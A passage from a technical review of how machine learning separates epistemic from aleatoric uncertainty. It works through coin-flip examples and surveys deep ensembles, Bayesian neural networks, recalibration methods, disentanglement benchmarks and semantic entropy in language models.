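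$$\underbrace{h(p_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{h(p_n) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p_\infty)\big]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h(p_\infty)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the data the real process would produce, not the data the model expects. (Mutual information, by contrast, is calculated from the model alone, so it only estimates the reducible part.) The definition doesn't require the learner to hold several theories or use Bayes' rule.

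The table below applies it to the next flip of coin B, when the same coin stays in use. Each later row differs from the first in one of the three components.

| Loss function | Learning method | Policy | Total | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, in bits | Bayes' rule | Flip coin B | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 1 for a wrong call, 0 for a right one | Bayes' rule | Flip coin B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
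| Surprise, in bits | Bayes' rule, using only the latest flip | Flip coin B | 1 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
| Surprise, in bits | Treat the first flip as proof of how the coin always lands | Flip coin B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surprise, in bits | Bayes' rule | Flip coin A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the coins are redrawn, the whole bit of uncertainty is irreducible if we record only the results. If we also read the dots and know what they mean, 0.531 bits of it become reducible.

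The fourth row shows a weakness of the definition. A learner that becomes certain after one flip has removed all its uncertainty, so the whole bit counts as reducible even though the learner's forecasts are terrible. Uncertainty is "reducible" here if the learner will become more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. The paper warns that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and recommends checking forecasts against outside data.

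The long-run forecast should not depend on the policy or the order of the data if the true process is among the theories, the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly, and the policy eventually samples every region of the inputs. The paper describes these conditions as very strict, and any error in the theories or the updating makes the forecast depend on the policy.

Nobody has unlimited data, so the paper recommends estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help and paying less attention to the long-run split. For coin B, one flip reduces the uncertainty by an average of 0.320 bits, and two flips reduce it by 0.411. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, part of an engineering course, notes that time and resources also limit how far it is worth reducing the uncertainty in a river's width. Past some point, it is better to describe the width with a probability distribution than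 to keep measuring it.

### Questions that a chatbot can ask

Kirchhof and colleagues show that the line can move even when the type of input stays the same. A chatbot's input is a string of text, and a follow-up question only makes that string longer. When the agent is told to delete "old" customer records, the ambiguity looks aleatoric if the agent must act on the instruction as written, because it can't be reduced, but it is epistemic if the agent may ask what "old" means. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt this from an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in which uncertainty is epistemic until the agent stops asking questions, then aleatoric, then epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question.

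The post concludes that strictly dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric does harm in many practical tasks. It recommends that researchers start from the task and define exactly what they mean each time they use the terms. It doesn't propose dropping the terms, which appeared in the title or abstract of a new preprint nearly every day in 2024. It also cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly into either category.

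The chatbot example supports the request for definitions more than the claim that the categories are fuzzy. "Answer now" and "ask first" are two policies, and under each one the ambiguity is definitely either epistemic or aleatoric. Labeling the ambiguity "epistemic" or "aleatoric" without further detail leaves out which policy is assumed.

Later work has mostly accepted that the dividing line is relative and kept the two terms. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, cites Kirchhof and colleagues but defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain if the true probabilities given the chosen features were known. It notes that measuring more features can reduce this uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". Haußmann and colleagues depart from this view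 only for quantum randomness.

### World models that invent variables

A world model such as Scientist AI is supposed to generate its own theories, so it may come up with variables that nobody gave it. When a new variable helps predict an outcome, some of the uncertainty the model had treated as aleatoric becomes epistemic, because learning more about that variable could reduce it.

Suppose the system has data on redrawn coins, with a photograph of each, and has always treated the flips as fair. It then adds a variable for the colour of the dot. If it puts half of its weight on the theory that the dots are irrelevant and a quarter on each of the two possible meanings, its aleatoric uncertainty about the next flip falls from 1 bit to 0.73 and its epistemic uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.27. It has lost no information and the coins are the same as before, so an operator who took the rise in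 epistemic uncertainty as a sign of trouble would be wrong.

But a new variable helps only if it persists or the system can observe it. The theory that each flip uses a new coin of one of two hidden kinds gives every sequence of flips the same probability as the theory that the coin is fair. No amount of flipping can distinguish the two theories, and they make the same forecasts.

Low epistemic uncertainty is also weak evidence that the remaining uncertainty is noise. Suppose that it takes ten extra bits to describe the dots and say that red means 90%. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the reported epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, is about 0.0005 bits, so the coin looks like almost pure noise. But if the dot theory is true, each flip favours it by 0.531 bits on average, and about 19 flips would make up for the ten bits. The system could therefore halve its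 uncertainty with little data, even though the mutual information is close to zero.

### Arbitrary or only conditional?

The choice between one lasting coin and a new coin for each flip isn't arbitrary, because data can favor one description over the other. A record of nine heads and one tail is about 20 times as probable if every flip uses the same coin, while five heads and five tails are about 165 times as probable if each flip uses a new coin. A world model that considers both possibilities can therefore learn from the data where to draw the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

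But some descriptions differ in ways that no data can settle. Suppose that the theories for coin A include the ordinary one, which gives heads a chance of 0.5, and also every possible list of the results of the next million flips. The system puts half of its weight on the ordinary theory and shares the other half equally among the lists. Each flip rules out half of the remaining lists and halves the probability that the ordinary theory gives to the results so far, so the two halves of the weight stay equal and the forecast stays at 0.5. Because each list predicts every flip with certainty, the lists have no entropy of their own, and the entropy decomposition gives 0.5 bits of aleatoric and 0.5 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even after a thousand flips. A different starting weight on the lists would give a different split.

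This figure is arbitrary because it depends only on how the theories are written down, not on anything observable. The definition in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* does better here. Under it, none of the uncertainty is reducible, because the forecast for the next flip stays at 0.5 no matter how many flips the system has seen. Mutual information measures what the system can learn from the data only if the theories describe something that persists across flips, such as a bias.

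In practice, an analyst can relabel the doubtful inputs and see whether the conclusions change. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up such a test for reactor safety, where it is often unclear whether an input is epistemic or aleatoric. They mention the view that the ambiguity is unimportant if it doesn't affect what a decision-maker would learn from the study. By that standard, the label doesn't matter for a plant with one safety valve, because the chance of failure is 0.5 whether the batch is a shared unknown or independent noise. It does matter for a plant with a backup valve, where the chance of losing both is 0.41 if the batch is a shared unknown and 0.25 if it is independent noise.

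## Where do deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks go wrong?

The entropy decomposition takes the theories and their weights as given. We can write them down for a coin, but for a photograph or a sentence they have to come from neural networks. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then only as good as the collection of networks. In some collections the networks agree too much, and in others they disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

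### Getting several theories out of neural networks

Suppose a network predicts a coin's flips from its diameter, and its training data contain thousands of flips of 20 mm and 30 mm coins but none of other sizes.

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times on these data, starting each run from different random parameters and usually changing the order of the examples. Every run must fit the flips of the 20 mm and 30 mm coins, so the networks agree about those. Nothing in the data forces them to agree about a 25 mm coin, and engineers hope the size of their disagreement will show how much the data leave open. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles of five networks are common and that each additional network adds less.

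A Bayesian neural network needs the posterior over the parameters, which nobody can calculate exactly. There are three common ways to approximate it:

- *Variational inference* starts from a simple family of distributions, typically a separate bell curve for each parameter, and adjusts the curves to bring them as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of values to learn, because each parameter now has a centre and a width.
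- *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units on every pass, when making predictions as well as in training. Each selection counts as one draw from the posterior.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* moves through the possible parameter settings so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is the most faithful of the three and very expensive.

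Each method gives a set of parameter settings, and engineers compare the forecasts from those settings as they would compare forecasts from the members of an ensemble.

### Random starts are not draws from the posterior

How much an ensemble's members disagree on inputs unlike their training data can depend on their random starting weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a target of 1. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 but never changes $w_2$, because $w_2$ doesn't affect the error when $x_2 = 0$. For a new input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, each copy of the model returns whatever random value its $w_2$ started with. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1, the variance between the copies' predictions is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, even though the training data is the same.

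Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that for linear models with more parameters than examples, the variance between ensemble members is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct Bayesian variance, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting values and $\tau$ is that of the prior. In a test with 60 parameters, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the results matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble's variance was correct only when $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

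Engineers can fix this by regularising each network towards its own random draw from the prior, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe as a form of approximate posterior inference, but most ensembles aren't trained this way. *JUCAL* lists other settings that affect disagreement, including the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, which engineers usually choose without considering disagreement. This can make an ensemble overconfident outside the range of its data. In the paper's toy example, the networks learn the right probabilities where there are data, but their disagreement increases far too little outside that range.

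Training can also remove disagreement that ought to be there. Suppose the networks are trained on many simulated worlds in which small coins are always fair. In half of the worlds, every large coin has a 90% chance of heads, and in the other half, every large coin has a 10% chance. A network sees flips of small coins from one world and forecasts a flip of a large coin from the same world. The small flips give no information about the large coins, so the best forecast is 0.5, and with enough training every network learns to give it.

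Young ran this test with ensembles of eight networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.531 bits throughout, the same as for coin B, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network correctly answers 0.5 because it has averaged the two theories internally, so comparing the networks does not reveal the epistemic uncertainty.

The same would apply to copies of the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. Each copy aims to return the posterior average, so disagreement between the copies would reflect approximation error, not uncertainty about theories. An ordinary ensemble, trained once on one dataset, is closer to the two-parameter model, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two extremes.

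### What ensemble disagreement does estimate

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives a more favourable account. It takes a frequentist approach, which measures how much a result would vary if somebody collected the data again. The *bootstrap* imitates this by refitting the model many times, each time reweighting the training examples at random. The paper proves that, as the data grow, the disagreement between the refitted models approaches the Bayesian mutual information, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples. For the unknown coin, the mutual information is about $0.72/n$ bits whatever the bias, or 0.0072 after 100 flips, close to the 0.007 that the exact calculation gave for a fair coin.

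When the model is a neural network, each refit changes both the weights on the examples and the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the seed and a part due to resampling the data. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies only the seed. They measured all three quantities on four tasks:

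| Task | Resampling part, relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate, relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

So the ensemble measures the seed part, the larger of the two, well. On these figures, an ensemble captures very roughly 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that this explains why ensembles work.

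However, the theorem doesn't cover the networks in the experiments. It assumes that the true process is among the theories and that the data eventually determine a single setting of the parameters. Under those conditions, perfect training would give the same network for every seed, so the seed part would be zero and the members of an ensemble would all agree. The seed part is large in the experiments because real networks don't meet the conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the total is close to the Bayesian value. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks.

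They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting data. A bigger ensemble does make the average forecast steadier, but it provides no information about which kind of coin B is.

### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) observed that larger Bayesian neural networks had less epistemic uncertainty than smaller ones trained on the same data, and called this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". We would expect larger networks to have more, because they can represent more theories. Kirsch reproduced the effect with ensembles and proposed an explanation.

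Suppose each network in a very large collection returns 0.9 or 0.1 for coin B with equal probability. We then divide the networks into groups, average the forecasts within each group, and treat each group as a single network.

| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups (bits) | Disagreement within groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 0.405 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.502 |

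The total is 0.531 bits in every row, but the groups' averages alone show less and less of it. Kirsch calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*. He confirmed it by training 24 image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and regrouping them in steps, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, and their disagreement became slightly worse at distinguishing those photographs from ones of animals and vehicles.

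Kirsch hypothesises that a single wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. He trained ensembles of ten networks of various widths to read handwritten digits. As the width increased, the mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, fell on digits and also on pictures of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy stayed about the same. Despite their lower estimates, the wider ensembles were slightly better at recognising the clothing as unfamiliar. But Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant deterioration in this ability when they trained on colour photographs.

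If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract the members. Kirsch searched one wide network for ten subnetworks that overlapped as little as possible but still classified the digits correctly. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. However, their average prediction was worse than the intact network's at detecting unfamiliar images, and similar tests on larger vision models gave mixed results. Kirsch says the findings fit his hypothesis but do not prove it. A related theory reaches the same result by showing that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their initial weights.

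Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for the same trend in language models. They measured disagreement by how much the prediction error falls when they pool the models' forecasts. This leaves out any error that all the models share. If every model forecasts 0.7 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, each one's expected loss is 0.168 bits per flip higher than if it had forecast 0.9, but the disagreement is zero.

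In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' data, making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and reduced the shared error by about 32% to 53%. So disagreement shrinks with size, as Kirsch found, but it accounts for a growing share of the error that a better model could remove. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on how predictable text is in principle, which they could only estimate.

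### Does an ensemble add anything to a larger network?

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as one of them, and the same compute could go to a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, its uncertainty estimates and its performance on unfamiliar data. Disagreement between the members, however the researchers measured it, did not meaningfully improve the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. It was highly correlated with how much a single larger model improved on a smaller one.

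The newer work on language models only partly changes this picture. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Most ensembles still had higher error, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Some ensembles had lower error on specialised text such as chess games, music notation and mathematical proofs. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually have lower error on every kind of text, but that extrapolates beyond the models tested.

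These comparisons measure the quality of the pooled forecast. A single larger network that matches an ensemble's forecasts still returns 0.5 for both coin A and coin B, so it cannot tell them apart as the ensemble can. The finding about disagreement is more troubling, because people most want disagreement to be informative on unfamiliar data.

### One peak out of many

The posterior of a neural network usually has many separate peaks, each a different region of parameter settings that fit the data. Variational inference tends to find only one of them. Suppose the posterior over coin B's bias has two equally large, narrow peaks, at 0.1 and 0.9, and we approximate it with a single bell curve. Variational inference minimises the KL divergence of the curve from the posterior, which becomes very large if the curve puts weight where the posterior has almost none. A curve wide enough to cover both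 peaks would do this, because it would put a lot of weight on biases near 0.5. A curve that matches one peak exactly has a divergence of only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The method therefore fits one peak, forecasts 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5, and reports almost no epistemic uncertainty.

Dropout also stays close to a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg use this to explain why both methods have done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks, since the networks in an ensemble have different random starts and tend to settle on different peaks. The ensembles' lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Another problem with dropout is that the share of units switched off controls both how strongly training restrains the network and the size of its uncertainty estimates.

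### Overconfidence between clusters of data

For the network that has seen only 20 mm and 30 mm coins, dropout may be unable to show more uncertainty at 25 mm, however much the theories disagree there. Take a network with one layer of hidden units. Unit $i$ outputs $h_i(x) = \max(0, a_ix + c_i)$ for a coin of diameter $x$, and the network's output, before conversion to a probability, is a sum of these with factors $w_i$. If dropout switches off each unit independently with probability $r$, the variance of the output is

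$$\mathrm{Var} f(x) = r(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and so is the sum. At 25 mm, halfway between the two clusters, the variance can't be higher than the average of its values at 20 mm and 30 mm. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be low everywhere between them.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proves limits of this kind for networks with one hidden layer that use dropout or variational inference with independent Gaussian weights. Deeper networks can avoid the problem in principle, but in the paper's experiments variational inference often led to similar errors.

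### Problems that remain with a better posterior

A more faithful posterior does not guarantee good forecasts. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reports that networks predicted better with a sharpened posterior. Sharpening raises the posterior to a power greater than one, which concentrates it on the best-fitting settings. For coin B after one head, squaring the weights changes the odds on the 90% theory from 9 to 81 and the forecast from 0.82 to 0.89, the same as if the coin had landed heads twice. If the theories and the prior are right, sharpening can only make forecasts worse on average, so an improvement points to a mistake in the prior, the model of the noise or the approximation.

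In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior with far more computation than anyone would use in practice. They saw little need to sharpen it and attributed most of the benefit of sharpening to data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the study also confirmed that approximations that use less computation often differ substantially from the reference posterior.

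But the more faithful posterior did poorly on inputs that differed from the training data. The two-parameter model shows how this can happen. Suppose $x_2$ is the brightness of a corner of a photograph, and the corner was black in every training image. The training data then don't constrain $w_2$, so its posterior equals its prior. When a camera adds noise to the corner, each draw from the posterior adds a random amount to the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters would have pushed $w_2$ to zero, so the model would have ignored the corner.

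A model is arguably right to be uncertain about a corner that has always been black. The forecasts get worse because the prior treats that corner as just as likely to matter as any other part of the picture.

### Different parameters, same theory

Most of these methods produce variety among parameters, but epistemic uncertainty about an outcome depends on variety among forecasts. Parameters can vary widely without changing the forecasts at all. For example, reordering the units in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units leaves its forecasts unchanged, and there are about $10^{158}$ possible orders. A posterior spread over all of them would look extremely uncertain, but learning the order wouldn't improve the forecast.

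Networks from separate training runs can also end up computing nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in ensembles of networks designed for linked data, such as papers that cite each other. Although the members had different parameters, the epistemic estimates were very small on standard datasets. The paper links this to smoothing, in which the networks blend the data of neighbouring items, limiting how far their predictions can differ.

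Ensembles that save compute by sharing part of their training or their parameters have even less variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained networks together up to some point, then separately on the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted formula, networks that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent networks, and networks that separate only for the last tenth of training disagree about 82% less. Training small add-on modules (LoRA) instead of all the parameters after a late separation reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

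Rewarding the networks in an ensemble for disagreeing doesn't help much. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual networks became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit. The members need to be different theories that fit the data about equally well, and a reward for being different doesn't produce them.

### Recalibrating the spread

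One reply is that the spread only needs rescaling. *JUCAL* does this with two constants. For a question with two answers, write $f_m$ for network $m$'s forecast in log-odds and $\bar f$ for the average over the networks. The method replaces each $f_m$ by

$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}$$

and then converts the results back to probabilities and averages them. Raising $c_1$ above 1 moves every network's forecast towards 0.5, which increases the aleatoric part. Raising $c_2$ above 1 moves the networks away from each other, which increases the epistemic part. If two networks forecast 0.6 and 0.8, setting $c_2 = 3$ and $c_1 = 1$ changes the forecasts to 0.36 and 0.91 and moves their average from 0.70 to 0.64. The method chooses the pair of constants that gives the highest probability to the true answers in a set of held-out data.

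Scaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately can correct an ensemble that overstates one and understates the other. The standard method, *temperature scaling* of the pooled forecast, has only one constant, so it raises or lowers all the uncertainty together. In the toy example where the networks disagree too little outside the range of the data, a large $c_2$, which scales their disagreement, widens the uncertainty there and barely changes it where the networks already agree.

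The main tests in *JUCAL* used 12 text-classification datasets and ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, the two constants reduced average surprise by up to 15%. The system also had to list up to 20% fewer answers to be nearly certain of including the right one. On most datasets, five recalibrated models did better than fifty models with ordinary temperature scaling. *JUCAL* describes the work as preliminary and notes that the calibration sets were rather large.

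But no value of $c_2$ can help when the networks agree completely, because the differences it multiplies are zero. The eight networks in Young's experiment that all learned to output 0.5 would still output 0.5.

A better pooled forecast also doesn't guarantee a better split. Suppose two networks forecast 0.6 and 0.4 for coin B. Setting $c_2$ to about 5.4 would turn these into the correct 0.9 and 0.1, but the average is 0.5 for every value of $c_2$, so the next flip of coin B can't show which value is right. The method therefore has to set $c_2$ using other questions, where the average does change with $c_2$. Those questions come from data that resemble the training data, and unfamiliar inputs may need a different value.

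Some direct evidence supports the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *JUCAL*, the epistemic estimate of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six pairs of datasets when the training data increased tenfold, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. Young criticises this kind of check because it assumes that more data of the same kind will always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the simulated worlds, more data on small coins does not reduce the uncertainty about large ones.

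### Sampling explicit theories

Another approach is to make each sample a separate theory from the start. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object step by step. It is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a score that the engineers choose. If the objects are theories and the score is prior times likelihood, the network samples theories from the posterior without summing the scores of all possible theories.

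For coin B after one head, a well-trained GFlowNet would sample the 90% theory nine times out of ten, matching its posterior weight. When two samples differ, they are different theories, rather than the same theory with a network's hidden units reordered.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu et al., 2022) uses a generative flow network to sample causal graphs, which use arrows to show which variables affect which. The network starts with no arrows and adds one at a time. Causal graphs suit this method because data often fit several of them equally well. Suppose a valve sticks and a pump overheats on the same days. The valve may affect the pump, or the pump may affect the valve, and both graphs forecast the next day's records equally well. But only the first graph predicts that repairing the valve would keep the pump cool. Sampling both graphs would therefore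 show a lot of epistemic uncertainty about the effect of the repair, but none about the next day's records.

The drawback is that the number of possible theories grows very quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 possible causal graphs without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. Bengio and colleagues want to use methods like these for Scientist AI, which would need far larger theories than researchers have tried so far, and whose designers would not know all of the variables in advance. The sampler is also a neural network, so it can miss a good theory, and its samples may then agree only because that theory is missing.

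## Do the two estimates measure different things when tested?

The entropy decomposition always produces two numbers, even when the underlying networks don't capture why a forecast is uncertain. To check whether these numbers track two kinds of uncertainty, researchers need test cases where they know the right answer independently of the model.

### What a fair test needs

Most image collections give each photograph only one label, so the noise in that label is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by asking many people to label the same photograph and treating the spread of their labels as the noise. They can also create uncertainty deliberately, by training on less data (which adds epistemic uncertainty) or scrambling some labels (which adds aleatoric uncertainty). *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) randomly swaps labels between certain pairs of classes, without changing the images, because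 standard image collections contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty.

Each estimate should respond to its own kind of uncertainty and ignore the other:

| Change | Epistemic estimate should | Aleatoric estimate should |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | fall | stay the same |
| More label noise | stay the same | rise |

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) use *consistency* to mean that an estimate responds to the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and *orthogonality* to mean that it ignores the other kind. They point out that most tests check only consistency. A system that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would pass these tests, because total uncertainty falls with more data and rises with more noise.

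*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) trained a network on 15,000 generated images with many levels of background noise. On new images, the aleatoric estimate generally rose with the noise and the epistemic estimate stayed constant, as they should. But the experiment didn't vary the amount of training data, so it couldn't show whether the aleatoric estimate also changes when data is scarce.

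### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used measurements where most earlier studies had relied on plots. They implemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, mainly with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, produce a spread of forecasts to which the entropy decomposition applies.

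For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both scores rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A second decomposition gave similar results. A user could therefore largely predict one score from the other.

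They also tested how well each method's scores, not just the two parts, captured each kind of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used the disagreement between people who labelled the same image. Almost every method's best score had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary photographs with artificially corrupted ones and checked which scores were higher for the corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which scores an image by its distance from the training images, did best. But it was the only method trained on corruptions of that kind and severity, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level more severe.

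No existing method gave a separated pair of estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues were more hopeful about combining two methods, the Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network's forecast. The score was unrelated to human disagreement, and its rank correlation with the entropy was only 0.15. But the entropy estimates total uncertainty, and the score can't distinguish the network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images. The pair may be useful, but it doesn't split the uncertainty about one forecast the way the calculation for coin B does.

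Total uncertainty did much better. On ImageNet, most methods flagged wrong answers about as well as an ordinary network, and this ability hardly changed even when corruption reduced accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, they got worse at flagging wrong answers as accuracy fell.

### When correlation is not a failure

Suppose a test set has 80 coins we know are two-headed and 20 coins like coin B. The exact calculation gives no uncertainty of either kind for the two-headed coins and about half a bit of each kind for the others. Both scores are correct, and they are perfectly correlated. If we replace ten of the coins like coin B with coins like coin A, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.34. So the correlation depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the quality of the estimates.

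De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, valid estimates of them must be too. They conclude that correlation between the estimates is not a good test of separation.

Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has seen fewer of them and should have higher epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty about them. To estimate the size of this effect, they measured the correlation between the models' epistemic scores and human disagreement. It was at most 0.45, far below 0.78, so they attribute the rest to the decomposition.

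The true figure could be higher than 0.45, because errors in either measurement weaken the correlation between them. Even the methods' best aleatoric scores had a correlation of only about 0.46 with the human labels. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of noise, since people who can't tell two breeds of dog apart will disagree about a clear photograph. Still, it seems unlikely that the two kinds of uncertainty are linked closely enough in the world for correlations near 0.99 to be correct.

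### Varying noise and data separately

De Jong and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, and then on all the data with between 0% and 100% of the labels scrambled. They compared four ways of producing a spread of forecasts on four datasets, which covered photographs, clothing, wine and brain signals.

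Each of the four cells in the table above has an ideal correlation of 1 or 0, and their error score is the average gap between that ideal and the absolute value of the measured correlation. Each correlation is between an uncertainty estimate and the network's error rate, which stands in for the uncertainty they added. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. A system that uses total uncertainty for both estimates would score about 0.5, since two of its four correlations would be right and two completely wrong.

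With the entropy decomposition, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.46 on average, only slightly better than reporting the total uncertainty for both estimates. An alternative, in which the network outputs its own estimate of the noise, scored between 0.51 and 0.73. The entropy decomposition was usually consistent, but its aleatoric estimate rose as the networks received more data.

An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet had the best score, 0.25. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of data almost perfectly and was nearly unaffected by label noise. But its aleatoric estimate was almost as strongly related to the amount of data as to label noise.

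Pretraining made the separation worse. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The error score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch, and the epistemic estimates were very small, as expected from networks that share most of their training. Mucsányi and colleagues had also used pretrained networks for ImageNet. Pretraining can't fully explain their results, because their CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch and gave even more strongly correlated scores.

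The test is also too strict, because even a learner that calculated everything exactly would fail its requirement that noise leave the epistemic estimate unchanged. Suppose a clerk misreports one flip of coin B in ten. The 90% theory then predicts a recorded head 82% of the time, and the 10% theory 18%. Before any flips, the aleatoric part rises from 0.469 to 0.680 bits, and the epistemic part falls from 0.531 to 0.320, because the total can't exceed 1 bit. An exactly calculated aleatoric estimate can also change with the amount of data, as it does for a coin of unknown bias that turns out to be two-headed.

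The two studies also measure separation at different levels. De Jong and colleagues compare averages over a whole test set, while Mucsányi and colleagues compare individual images. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee good estimates for individual images. An ensemble's average epistemic score could fall as it should when data are added, even if its scores for individual images are a poor guide to where more data are needed.

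### Sampled answers from language models

A chatbot can express the same answer in many ways, so the probabilities of particular sentences are a poor guide to its uncertainty. A common method uses the meaning of its answers instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" go together.
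3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which researchers call *semantic entropy*.

Suppose a model is asked "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" ten times, and it answers heat four times, fuel three times and oxygen three times. The semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, although all ten answers are correct. A model with no training data about fire that gave three different wrong answers with the same frequencies would also score 1.57 bits.

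Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. One example in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) is "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that can correctly name the champion in every sport may still give a different name each time, because the question doesn't specify the sport. The user could fix this by naming the sport, but the fire triangle question would still have more than one right answer however the user clarified it.

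Many tests use questions with a single answer, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. For example, *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that its datasets are well curated and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible. A method can do well on such tests without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Why entropy works until there are several right answers

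*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and why it stops working. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's, so it measures how wrong the model is.

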